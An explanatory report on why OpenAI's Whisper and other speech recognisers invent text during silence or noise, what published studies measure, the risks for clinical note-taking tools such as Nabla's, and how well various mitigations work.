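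The lack of complaints from 9 million visits is more informative than the 187 clips, because it comes from real use. If fabricated text as strange as the "terror knife" had appeared in most notes, some of the 45,000 clinicians would surely have objected. Whisper's worst fabrications were therefore unlikely to be reaching Nabla's notes at close to the rate in the top row of the table of visits.

But complaints are a poor measure of plausible inventions, because clinicians can only report errors they notice. Nabla's monitoring of edits has the same weakness. If a doctor overlooks an invented symptom and approves the note, the company has no edit to detect, and the visit looks like a success. Nabla's wording also doesn't rule out that it received some reports of fabricated text that it didn't consider significant.

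### What the companies have changed since

OpenAI has released several speech recognisers to succeed Whisper. OpenAI's *Introducing our next generation audio models* reports that its new models made fewer word errors than Whisper's second and third versions on a test covering more than 100 languages. A later announcement, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025), describes an internal test in which OpenAI played background noise and recordings containing silences to a new model, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. The model produced about 90% fewer fabrications than Whisper's second version and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's previous GPT-4o transcription models.

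That is a large improvement under the conditions that developers most often blame. But Salama gives only the reductions, not the underlying rates, so 90% fewer could mean a fall from 50% of recordings to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. If the study's spring 2023 rate of 1.4% per clip also fell by 90%, to 0.14%, the transcript of a 15-minute visit would still have about a 12% chance of containing fabricated text.

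In 2026 OpenAI introduced two more models, GPT-Transcribe for finished recordings and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* reports that the live model had an error rate of 9.6% on real-world recordings in nine languages, compared with 11.65% for the live version of Whisper. The announcement gives no rate for fabricated text.

The new models also let developers supply a list of words that speakers are likely to use, such as names of medicines. This should help with rare drug names, but it creates another way for unspoken words to enter a transcript. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers to check that the model doesn't insert listed words that nobody said. In a clinic, this error could add a real, correctly spelled drug name to the record of a patient who never mentioned it.

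On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027. Companies that send audio to that service will have to switch to another model. The shutdown does not affect copies that developers have already downloaded, or products based on the open model, such as Nabla's. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 7.8 million downloads a month for the large-v3-turbo version alone. The model's documentation still recommended against high-risk use.

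Nabla has kept its policy on audio. In June 2026, its help page *HIPAA*, named after the US health privacy law, stated that the company does not store audio by default and normally keeps other medical data for 14 days. According to its privacy page, Nabla processes the sound in small pieces and discards each one, so the full recording never exists on its systems. After the 14 days, the transcript is gone too, so Nabla has nothing to check the note against.

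Hospitals present this policy to patients as a privacy protection. University of Iowa Health Care tells patients in *What is Nabla?* that the software doesn't retain the audio and that their provider reviews each note before it enters the record.

According to Nabla's *Feedback*, a clinician who reports a problem can attach audio, but only the last two minutes. If a doctor finishes a half-hour appointment and finds an invented symptom in the draft from the opening minutes, the clip will not include that part of the conversation.

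## Why does the model write sentences when nobody is speaking?

OpenAI described the problem nearly two years before the Associated Press did. In the 2022 paper that introduced Whisper, Radford and colleagues list "complete hallucination", in which the transcript has nothing to do with the recording, among the model's remaining faults. They call such errors "decidedly non-human". A human typist might hear "fifteen" as "fifty" but wouldn't invent sentences during a pause, as Whisper sometimes does because of the way it produces text.

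### From sound to text

Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. It works through a longer recording one window at a time and pads a shorter one with silence. In the original version, the software measures the loudness of 80 frequency bands a hundred times a second. The first half of the model, the encoder, converts each window's measurements into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for each fiftieth of a second.

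The decoder then writes the transcript in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each piece in its vocabulary, using both the encoder's numbers and the text it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(text | audio) = P(piece 1 | audio) × P(piece 2 | piece 1, audio) × … × P(stop | all the pieces, audio)

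The vertical bar means "given", and "stop" is a marker that ends the transcript.

Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Like the model behind ChatGPT, it predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, but it also uses the recording. In a long recording, the earlier text can include the transcript of the previous window. OpenAI trained the decoder this way hoping that context would help it resolve unclear sounds. In the company's tests on long recordings, supplying the earlier text cut the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%.

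Context can also outweigh the sound. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, generated 700 spoken sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper made errors that followed the context in 153 of them (22%). Those errors were mishearings of actual speech. If a window contains no speech, the audio gives the decoder very little information to correct its predictions about the text.

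The model also has no ordinary way to write silence. To produce an empty transcript, it has to output the stop marker as its first piece. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how that can fail in a window containing only the hum of a fridge.

| Text so far | Likeliest next piece | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Thank" (30%) | 20% |
| "Thank" | "you" (95%) | 1% |
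| "Thank you" | stop (55%) | 55% |

In its simplest mode, Whisper picks the most likely piece at each step, so here it writes "Thank you" and stops. The probability of that transcript is 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.55, or about 16%. The empty transcript was more likely, at 20%, but the decoder had ruled it out by choosing "Thank" at the first step. If someone had said "My knee hurts", the sound would have made "My" by far the most likely first piece, and "Thank" would have had almost no chance.

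Choosing one piece at a time does not fully explain the fabrications. Whisper has a setting that compares several whole transcripts before choosing one, which should help if the example were the full explanation. But in one experiment in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tracking five candidates instead of one raised the rate of detected fabrications from 19.5% to 28.2%.

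Whisper also has a built-in check. OpenAI trained the decoder to predict a special marker when a window contains no speech. The marker's probability wasn't reliable enough on its own, so the software discards the text only if that probability is above 60% and the average probability of the pieces is below about 37%. (The average is a geometric mean, and OpenAI states the limit as a log probability of −1.) In the fridge example, the pieces of "Thank you" average 54%, so the software keeps the phrase however high the marker's probability is.

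*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that real fabrications often pass the check because the decoder gives them high probabilities. The no-speech score is often low as well. The two tests are not independent, since the same decoder writes the text and supplies both scores.

If the average probability is too low, or the text is very repetitive, the software tries again with some randomness in its choice of pieces. Clear speech produces high probabilities, so the software does not retry. This may be why the invented sentences in the 2024 study changed between April and May while the accurate text stayed the same.

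### Captions in the training data

The decoder learns from its training data which text is likely. OpenAI cut its web recordings into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. When the team inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors, they found many transcripts that covered only part of the audio or were misaligned with it. They removed poor sources, but some mismatched transcripts probably remained. If a caption appears while only music is playing, the training example pairs music with a sentence, which makes the model more likely to produce that sentence when it receives music again.

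The last seconds of a video are a likely source of such pairs. A caption thanking viewers for watching may stay on screen after the presenter stops talking, or a subtitler may add a credit over the music. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* found the phrase "subtitles by the amara org community" in 0.46% of Whisper's fabricated outputs. Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos. Presenters have little reason to read that credit aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learned it from captions that matched no speech.

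OpenAI did train the model on some segments without speech, for which the correct output was the no-speech marker. But the team deliberately used only a fraction of the silent segments it had, so the training data contained fewer examples of when to write nothing than it could have. The paper doesn't give the fraction.

OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders have to infer what it contains from Whisper's output. But the company's account of an earlier fault supports the explanation. During development, Whisper tended to add speakers' names, which were plausible but nearly always wrong. Many of the web transcripts used in training named the speaker, who could rarely be identified from 30 seconds of audio. The team then trained Whisper briefly on transcripts without speaker labels, and the invented names stopped.

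### Tests on audio without speech

The simplest way to study fabricated text is to give Whisper recordings in which nobody speaks, because any words it writes must be invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* reports a test of this kind on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, artificial noise and silence. The test left out music because the labels didn't reliably show which tracks had singing. Whisper-large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of the recordings (40.3%).

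"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the fabricated outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. "So", "okay" and "I'm sorry" were also common. But about a third of the outputs appeared only once in the experiment. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes similar tests in which Whisper transcribed a crowing rooster as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up".

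The kind of sound made only a moderate difference. Across six broad categories, the rate ranged from 31% for background noise to 49% for sounds with no clear source. The length of the recording mattered more. The researchers cut or joined 200 sounds to make versions of different lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions. The text usually differed from what Whisper had written for the original recording, so a particular noise doesn't reliably produce a particular sentence.

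Zolkepli found higher rates for the same model. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room, 97.0% of 600 clips of music, and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds that he chose because their labels listed no voices. The room-tone figure is imprecise because each clip counts for 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing, so some of the words the model wrote for it may be genuine.

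### Why the published rates differ

Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. Zolkepli's model wrote something for every clip without speech, but on 38% of the room-tone clips the output contained no words, only something like a lone full stop. Researchers who count any output would report 100% for the room-tone clips, while those who count only output with words would report 61.9%.

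Whisper's built-in check also affects the measured rate of fabricated text. Three teams ran whisper-large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a standard collection of 8,732 short clips of city noise, and got three different rates. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate, which counts any output.

| Study | What counted as a fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output, even punctuation | 99.97% |
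| Aparin and colleagues | A clip that passed Whisper's two-part check | about 95% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | Any output left after discarding clips with a no-speech score above 60% | 76.08% |

Although the rate in the top row is near-total, most of the fabrications were very short. For 55.2% of the clips, the entire transcript was the word "so", and only 8.5% of the fabrications were longer than five pieces of text. A stray "so" in a consultation would probably do no harm.

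The choice of recordings can change the result far more than the method of counting. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on several public collections and looked for two signs of failure: long repetitions, and words where a separate program detected no speech. He found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut sound from YouTube, and in 2.9% of clips from recorded meetings. GigaSpeech also includes YouTube audio, along with podcasts, but its makers had cut the recordings to the parts with speech, and the rate there was 0.41%. A developer who tests only on carefully trimmed speech could wrongly conclude that the problem hardly exists.

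A consultation falls between these extremes, since it contains pauses and room noise but also a lot of speech. Of these experiments, the one most like a consultation again comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. The researchers took 80 spoken clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before them, after them or both.

| Length of each added sound | Transcripts with detected fabrications |
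|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

The researchers noticed that fabrications rose markedly once the total audio length passed 30 seconds, when Whisper has to start a second window. One likely reason is that the second window may contain little or no speech. Across all lengths, adding pure silence caused fabrications in 17.1% of transcripts, compared with 21.1% for added sounds.

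This is stronger evidence that gaps can cause fabricated text than the 2024 study's comparison of pauses, because the speech stayed the same and only the gap changed. It applies mainly to long gaps, such as those when a doctor examines a patient without talking or leaves the room with the recorder running. A one-second pause had almost no effect. The experiment missed some fabrications because its automatic detector recognised only repetitions and phrases from a list of known inventions.

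### Inside the model

Several teams have tried to find the parts of Whisper responsible for fabricated text. Wang and colleagues studied the decoder's self-attention heads, small components that control how much each part of the earlier text influences the next piece. Each decoder layer has 20 heads. The researchers switched heads off by number and ran the model on the city noises again. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the share of clips with any output from 99.97% to 24.10%.

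The paper concludes that three of the 20 heads account for over 75% of the fabrications, but each number appears to refer to one head in every layer. Large-v3's decoder has 32 layers, so the three numbers cover 96 of 640 heads. These heads also help with accurate transcription, since switching them off raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Their effects don't simply add up, because switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more fabrications than switching off head 1 alone.

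Zolkepli's training experiments suggest that a different part of the model is involved. Retraining only the attention components barely reduced the words Whisper wrote for audio with no voices. Also retraining the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reduced them in all 15 matched comparisons. The two results are compatible if several parts contribute, but together they make it unlikely that one small faulty component is the only cause.

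Whisper's internal numbers contain information about whether anyone is speaking. Glazer and colleagues gave it 400 clips of speech and 400 clips without speech, focusing on sounds for which it wrote coherent words. They trained a simple classifier on the decoder's internal numbers at the end of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. The decoder had written words for both groups, so having this information did not stop it from fabricating text.

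The perfect score probably overstates how easy the task would be in a clinic. The speech and the noises came from different collections, and the classifier's inputs were taken after the decoder had finished writing. The classifier could therefore have used differences in the recordings or in the transcripts, since "thank you" is quite unlike a sentence from an audiobook. A silent minute in the middle of an appointment would be a harder test.

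Aparin and colleagues examined the encoder, which runs before the decoder writes any text. Using only non-speech recordings, they tried to predict which would get past Whisper's built-in check. Given one recording that did and one that didn't, their classifier ranked the pair correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the problem therefore arises before the decoder starts. Because the test included no speech, the score doesn't measure how well the classifier can distinguish invented text from a transcript of real speech.

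Testing recognisers without a decoder like Whisper's is another way to study the decoder's role. Wang and colleagues tested a model from the chip company Nvidia that uses a method called CTC. CTC assigns each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a blank, so the model can routinely output nothing, and it doesn't build on the text it has already produced. The model wrote something for 13.52% of the city noises, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. The two models were also trained on different data, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap.

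Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested two other Nvidia models on 10,058 recordings, many of them distorted. One uses CTC, and the other, an RNN-T, does use the text it has already written. The researchers flagged transcripts that differed greatly from what the speaker said, and a language model judged whether each was a fluent invention. It confirmed 1 of 185 flagged transcripts as inventions for the CTC model and 8 of 116 for the RNN-T. Some of those are debatable. In one, a speaker said that birds "still look like a dinosaur" and the model wrote "look like a diamond sword", which sounds similar enough to count as a mishearing.

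The researchers then disabled the last block of each model's encoder, which left the rest of the model with a poor representation of the sound. The models produced garbled text and repetitions. The researchers judged 354 transcripts from this and related experiments, and none was a fluent invention. A poor representation of the sound is therefore not enough to produce a believable sentence. In Whisper, the fluency probably comes from the decoder, which learned from an enormous amount of written text. Radford and colleagues suspected that the decoder was also part of the reason Whisper works so well on unfamiliar recordings.

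### Stock phrases and continuations

The sentences that Koenecke and colleagues found most troubling were usually connected to the conversation, unlike most of the text that Whisper writes over isolated noises. In the clip about bread and peanut butter, both invented endings were believable next steps in a recipe.

The formula for the decoder accounts for both kinds of fabricated text. When the audio is an isolated noise, the decoder has no earlier text to use, so it writes what captions most often contain. After a sentence about butter, the earlier text makes other sentences about cooking more likely. The clips in the 2024 study lasted ten seconds on average, so Whisper would have filled the remaining 20 seconds of a typical window with silence. After writing the real sentence, the decoder had to either stop or add another, with no speech left to guide it. Stock phrases can also follow real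 speech, as when Whisper added a message thanking viewers for watching after a line about Cinderella.

If Whisper invents a treatment in a patient's transcript, the invented text is more likely to be a continuation of what the patient said than a stock phrase. This is an inference from how the model works and from the research clips, since none of these experiments used patients' records. The most common stock phrases don't mention drugs or illnesses, and a doctor would delete "thanks for watching" from a note. A continuation takes its subject from what the patient has just said. "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" came after a speaker had mentioned a virus. In another clip reported by Koenecke and colleagues, a man said that his wife had called the doctor although he kept insisting nothing was wrong. Whisper added "you got quite a handicap", followed by a question about what kind of handicap "she"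 had.

Silence may be riskier in a clinic than the tests on isolated noises suggest. In those tests, the decoder had no earlier conversation to draw on. In a consultation, it may have the transcript of the previous window, so a silent window after a discussion of chest pain could produce a sentence about chest pain instead of "thank you". The experiment that added gaps to real speech would have missed most such sentences, because they wouldn't be on its list of known phrases.

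Further training a model on medical conversations, as Nabla did, may well make fabrications rarer. But it presumably also makes medical sentences more likely when the decoder writes text without speech, so any remaining fabrications would fit a patient's record better.

### Fabricated text in other companies' models

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) show in *HALAS* that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. In 2024 it had seemed limited to that company, because five competitors' products produced no comparable fabrications on the clips where Whisper had invented text. The researchers ran seven models on 119 hours of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors. The speakers came from 27 countries, and the calls are divided into 57,390 short segments.

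The researchers compared the seven transcripts of each segment and chose the segments on which the models disagreed most, reasoning that these were the hardest. Paid annotators listened to each clip and marked any transcribed words that matched nothing in the audio. Two people worked on each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers excluded clips without speech, so every fabrication in the final set of 3,611 clips came from a recording of someone talking.

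| Model | Clips with fabricated text |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% |
| Nvidia Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B | 33.6% |
| Nvidia Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% |
| CrisperWhisper, a modified large-v2 | 21.4% |

All three Nvidia models fabricated text more often than Whisper large-v3. The exact order means little, because the selection depended on which models disagreed with one another, and four of the seven models were versions of Whisper. Still, the result shows that models from companies other than OpenAI also fabricate text.

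Barański and colleagues deliberately collected difficult clips, and they warn that these percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The annotators found errors of this kind in 858 of large-v3's transcripts, which is 1.5% of all 57,390 segments. That is a rough minimum for the whole collection, because nobody checked the segments that the researchers left out, and those may contain more errors.

The seven models come from only two families, OpenAI's and Nvidia's. The test did not include models from Google, Amazon or the other companies in the 2024 comparison. Nvidia's models may not be fully independent of Whisper. Zolkepli reports that Nvidia trained later versions of Canary and Parakeet on transcripts that Whisper had helped to produce, and the versions in this test may have had similar training data.

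Much of the invented text was short and familiar. On average, a model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its fabrications, and every model's list included "thank you", "okay", "yeah", "question" and "ahead". The last two suit a call where an operator invites the next questioner to go ahead. Some of these words may have come from the edges of the clips, where a neighbouring word had been cut off, but they also fit the idea that the models add words that are common in that setting.

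The researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to rate how much each fabrication changed the meaning of what the speaker had said. It rated more than 25% of those from large-v3, CrisperWhisper and Parakeet as severe, and more than 38% of those from large-v2 and the two Canary models. Most of the rest were harmless filler, and few fell in the middle category.

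## Can speech recognition be made to stay silent?

Developers can remove silence from a recording before Whisper transcribes it, discard suspicious text afterward, or change the model itself. All of these methods reduce fabricated text, but many also delete words that people said. Researchers have tested them mainly on recordings without speech, so the evidence is weaker for fabricated text that Whisper produces while someone is talking.

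### Removing silence before transcription

Voice activity detection runs before speech recognition. The detector estimates how likely each short stretch of sound is to contain a voice, and the software passes only the likely stretches to the speech recogniser. If the detector makes no mistakes, the recogniser never receives a silent stretch.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* tested this method using WhisperX, a tool that removes non-speech audio and then runs Whisper. On three collections of noises, whisper-large-v3 alone wrote text for an average of 47.2% of the clips, and WhisperX reduced this to 5.2%. WhisperX also kept all 5,559 clips of real speech in the test and made fewer word errors than Whisper alone.

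Those speech clips came from audiobooks, whose readers speak clearly into a microphone. Detectors are less reliable in noisier conditions. Wang and colleagues report that Silero, a popular detector, correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a standard collection of everyday sounds. Many of the misclassified clips would go on to Whisper, whose own check might not stop them.

A detector can also cut a recording in the wrong place. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper invented more text when a clip ended before the speaker had finished, so a detector that trims a trailing word could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. OpenAI offers an automatic setting that evens out a recording's loudness and then uses voice activity detection to choose where to divide it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Speech to text*, warns those who divide recordings themselves not to split them mid-sentence.

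Even a perfect speech detector would leave some fabricated text, because Whisper also invents words while people are talking, as it did in the earnings calls that Barański and colleagues studied.

### Whisper's own safeguards

Besides its no-speech check, Whisper's software transcribes a window of audio again when the text is repetitive or the decoder's confidence is low, adding more randomness at each attempt. It detects repetition by compressing the text, as a zip program would, because repetitive text shrinks more than ordinary text.

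Adding randomness can stop a decoder from repeating a word when the most likely next word is always the one it has just produced. It helps less with silence, because there is no correct sentence to find and a second attempt may produce different made-up text.

Developers can make the no-speech check stricter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports the results of changing the check's limit for Whisper's medium-sized model.

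| Discard the text if the no-speech score exceeds | Noise clips with text | Real speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| 60% (the default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 40% | 13.1% | 0.80% |

For this model, the stricter limit seems worthwhile. Lowering it from 60% to 40% removed more than half of the fabrications and discarded fewer than one extra speech clip in a hundred. But lowering the limit to 50% did little for large-v3, reducing the rate only from 47.2% to 46.0%. Large-v3 often gives noise a low no-speech score, so a slightly stricter limit doesn't filter it out.

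Some products lack these safeguards. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models for many customers at once, has no settings for the no-speech, confidence or repetition limits, or for stopping Whisper from using the previous window's text. Two products can therefore run the same version of Whisper and produce fabricated text at different rates. Developers can still run voice activity detection before the model and phrase filters after it, as separate programs, although Zolkepli argues that such systems lose both.

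### Filtering known phrases

Whisper often fabricates the same phrases, so developers can delete them from the finished transcript. Zolkepli combined four public lists of these phrases into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. One list came from Nvidia, which uses it to remove Whisper's fabrications from training data.

Zolkepli tested the collection on 4,421 real recordings in which a detector had found no speech. Of the outputs from large-v3, 53.6% exactly matched a listed phrase, as did 72.1% of those from the faster turbo version. But roughly 18% to 22% of the outputs for clips that contained speech also matched. Some of those matches may have been fabrications too, but people do say "thank you" and "okay". Zolkepli concludes that a filter works only if the software has already determined that the recording contains no speech, in which case it could discard the text without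 consulting a list.

A short list does much worse. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes a filter made from the phrases Whisper produced for one set of noises. The filter only reduced the average rate across the three noise collections from 47.2% to 44.1%.

In a clinic, a filter that deletes listed phrases would remove the harmless "thanks for watching" but miss an invented sentence about antibiotics, because that sentence wouldn't be on the list. If the list included "okay", the filter could also erase a patient's agreement to an operation.

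### Retraining the model on noise

Another approach is to train Whisper on recordings of noise, each paired with an empty transcript. Wang and colleagues trained only the three groups of attention heads that they had linked to most of the fabrications, using 105 hours of noise and music. After five passes through the data, the model wrote text for 15.51% of city noises, down from 99.97%. The number of outputs longer than five pieces of text fell from 742 to 91.

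The word error rate on clear English speech barely changed, rising from 2.12% to 2.19%. The researchers called the retrained model Calm-Whisper. It may do less well on other sounds, because they used the same city noises to choose the heads and to test the model. They had not released it, so the team behind the projection study could not test it.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the whole decoder on the same noise. That model produced text for only 0.01% of the city noises, but its word error rate on speech was 100% because it had learned to output almost nothing for any input.

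CrisperWhisper, which the company nyra health developed from large-v2, has a more varied training mix. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024), in *CrisperWhisper*, describe training it mostly on speech, with 1% of the examples pairing noise with an empty transcript. They tested it on the recordings that had caused fabrications in the 2024 study and found no harmful inventions, though the model repeated itself in 10 recordings. They removed those repetitions by deleting any word that supposedly lasted less than a twentieth of a second.

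In Barański and colleagues' later test on difficult earnings calls, CrisperWhisper invented text in 21.4% of the clips, about half the rate of large-v2. This is some of the best evidence that retraining can help with real speech, but it also shows that a model that passed the earlier test can still fabricate text often.

### Adjusting the model while it runs

Two teams changed Whisper's internal values during transcription without retraining it, a method called steering. Aparin and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the encoder's values into 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at any moment. They found the ten features that best predicted whether a noise would get past Whisper's built-in check, then shifted each one away from the values that predicted it would.

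Steering two encoder layers in this way reduced the share of noises that passed the check from 86.88% to 27.33%. It also made transcripts of speech less accurate, by an amount that depended heavily on the language. On clear English speech, the word error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70%. On one set of Chinese recordings, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, which would make the transcripts useless. A hospital that tested such a system only in English would miss this problem. The researchers suggest that the Chinese results were so poor partly because the autoencoder's training included no Chinese speech.

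The other team, whose method gives *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* its title, worked on the decoder. The researchers compared its internal numbers for noises that produced text with those for noises that didn't, and looked for the directions in which the two groups differed most. If h is the list of numbers at one step and b is such a direction, with a length of one, the software replaces h with:

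h′ = h − (h · b) b

The term h · b measures how far h points along b, so the subtraction removes the part of h along b. For large-v3, the team removed four directions in one late layer.

Applying this to every recording reduced the average rate on noise from 47.2% to 0.9%, but Whisper then discarded about 11% of the clips of real speech. When the team applied it only to recordings where Whisper's initial no-speech score was at least 5%, the rate on noise was 4.1% and Whisper discarded between 1.4% and 2.9% of the speech.

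The researchers prefer this second version because it discards much less speech and still suppresses most of the text fabricated from noise. They also note that, unlike WhisperX, it needs no separate detector. Judging by their figures, though, WhisperX is the better choice for most purposes, since it did almost as well on noise and discarded no speech.

### What a quieter model deletes

Zolkepli measured this trade-off by testing each model on two kinds of recording. One contained no speech. In the other, a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often invents. A good model would write nothing for the first and transcribe the second. The comparison included two models that the developer Mesolitica had adapted for Malaysian speech, partly by training them on noise.

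| Model | Silent clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, clear English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Mesolitica, from large-v2 | 35.7% | 31.3% | 3.5% |
| Mesolitica, from turbo | 16.7% | 41.1% | 10.6% |

Mesolitica's turbo model wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips, the lowest share of any model tested. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the OpenAI model it was made from. In another test, using clips of a word or phrase repeated a known number of times, Mesolitica's model wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips.

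The table alone doesn't prove that the models' tendency to stay silent caused the lost speech, because the spoken phrases were in 83 languages and both Mesolitica models had become much worse at languages other than Malay and English. Zolkepli's training runs provide stronger evidence. When he trained large-v3 without the spoken phrases, on a mix in which 77% of the clips had empty transcripts, the quietest version wrote words for only 7.1% of the real recordings without speech. But it recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases, and its word error rate on clear English roughly tripled. The retrained decoder that wrote almost nothing and the projection that discarded 11% of speech failed in the same way.

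In a consultation, short, quiet answers are probably the most likely to be lost. Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether she has ever thought about harming herself, and she murmurs "sometimes". If the software treats the murmur as noise, the transcript will omit her answer. The language model may then leave the subject out of the note or, worse, write that she has no such thoughts. The software could also drop the answer of a patient who says "no, no, no" when asked whether he takes blood thinners, if it handles repetition as Mesolitica's model did.

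These cases are hypothetical, and none of the experiments used recordings of medical appointments. Whether such a deletion does more harm than an invented sentence depends on what the patient said. A doctor reading the transcript can question an invented sentence but can't see that an answer was deleted.

### Training on silence and speech together

Zolkepli's solution was to train Whisper both on recordings where a phrase such as "thank you for watching" would be a mistake and on recordings where someone says it. The model then has to use the sound to tell the two apart, whereas if it were trained only on the mistakes, it could improve its score by writing the phrase less often, whatever the sound.

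Nobody had a large collection of recordings of people saying the phrases Whisper often fabricates, so Zolkepli made one with text-to-speech software. He chose phrases that had appeared at least twice in the lists and produced 29,112 clips, keeping 6,267 for testing. He then trained large-v3 in 33 different ways, running each once with the spoken phrases and once without them.

Adding the phrases made the model write words for fewer of the recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs, and recover more spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the original, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. None of the existing models had improved on both measures.

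The result on silence is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from 42 clips of artificial room tone, on which failures fell from 26 to one. On the 4,421 real recordings without speech, the best version still produced text for 47.8%, compared with 99.9% for the original. Voice activity detection would have filtered out all 4,421, because Zolkepli had used a detector to select them.

The model also became less accurate on ordinary speech. Its word error rate on clear English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable product. Among the versions within that limit, the lowest rate of writing words for real recordings without speech was 61.1%. Across 58 languages, the average character error rate was 39.8% for the best version, up from 30.5% for the original model.

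It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the particular phrases. Adding them reduced the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, and adding the same number of ordinary sentences might have helped too. Zolkepli regards the change in balance as part of how the method works, but he didn't test ordinary sentences for comparison. Synthetic voices may also be easier to recognise than the voice of a tired patient across a room.

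Even so, the experiment shows why removing fabrications from training data isn't enough. Companies that train new models on Whisper's transcripts often filter out the invented ones first. This leaves few recordings whose correct transcript is blank, so the new model has little chance to learn when to write nothing.

### Flagging suspicious text

Software can also keep a doubtful passage and flag it for a person to check, so that a wrong guess doesn't erase what the patient said. This requires detecting fabricated text in transcripts of real speech, which is harder than detecting noise.

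Barański and colleagues tested several detectors on HALAS, their annotated earnings-call clips. The best used the decoder's internal numbers from three layers, taken at the end of each transcript. It found 58.5% of the transcripts that contained fabricated text, a share known as recall. Of the transcripts it flagged, 53.9% really contained some, a share known as precision. The F1 score combines the two:

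F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector scored 56.1% out of a possible 100%. The score is low if either figure is low, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything or only the most obvious case. The same detector scored 77.3% on speech to which researchers had added other sounds, so artificial tests can make detection look easier than it is.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) improved on that result in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. Their detector tracks the decoder's internal numbers through the whole transcript, not only at the end. They also tested methods that compare Whisper's text with a careful human transcript, which would not exist for a medical appointment.

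| Detector | Needs a human transcript | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence, repetition and no-speech scores | No | 23.6% |
| Language model | No | 32.8% |
| Statistics about the text and its timing | No | 37.7% |
| Decoder's internal numbers, whole transcript | No | 62.1% |
| Language model | Yes | 58.7% |
| Statistics about the text and its timing | Yes | 62.8% |
| Internal numbers and statistics combined | Yes | 68.3% |

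The language model did poorly without a human transcript because invented sentences usually read like real ones. The low score for Whisper's own figures also helps explain why its safeguards miss so much.

The detector that scored 62.1% found two-thirds of the fabrications, but it would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Its published results imply it wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean transcripts. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 segments contain fabricated text, which is the minimum rate HALAS implies for large-v3. The detector would find 10 of them but also flag about 85 clean segments, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false. The real proportion may be lower, because HALAS contains unusually difficult clips.

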